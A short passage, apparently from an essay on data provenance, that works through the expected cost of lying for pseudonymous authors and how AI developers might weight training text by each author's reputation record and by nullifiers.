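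Suppose an author's good record is worth $1,000 to them, readers discover one false claim in ten, and any such discovery destroys the record. A lie then costs the author $100 on average. If the author could buy a new credential for $30 and readers trusted newcomers as much as anyone else, the average cost would be $3. An author with more to lose is less likely to make a false claim, so their claims are better evidence. One signed page can therefore deserve more weight than several unsigned ones, which no method of counting pages would show.

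Training on web text does not currently work this way. A developer would have to check claims, keep a record for each pseudonym, and give less weight to authors who had misled it before when training its next model. If each developer used its own nullifiers, an author caught misleading one developer could start with a clean record at another.
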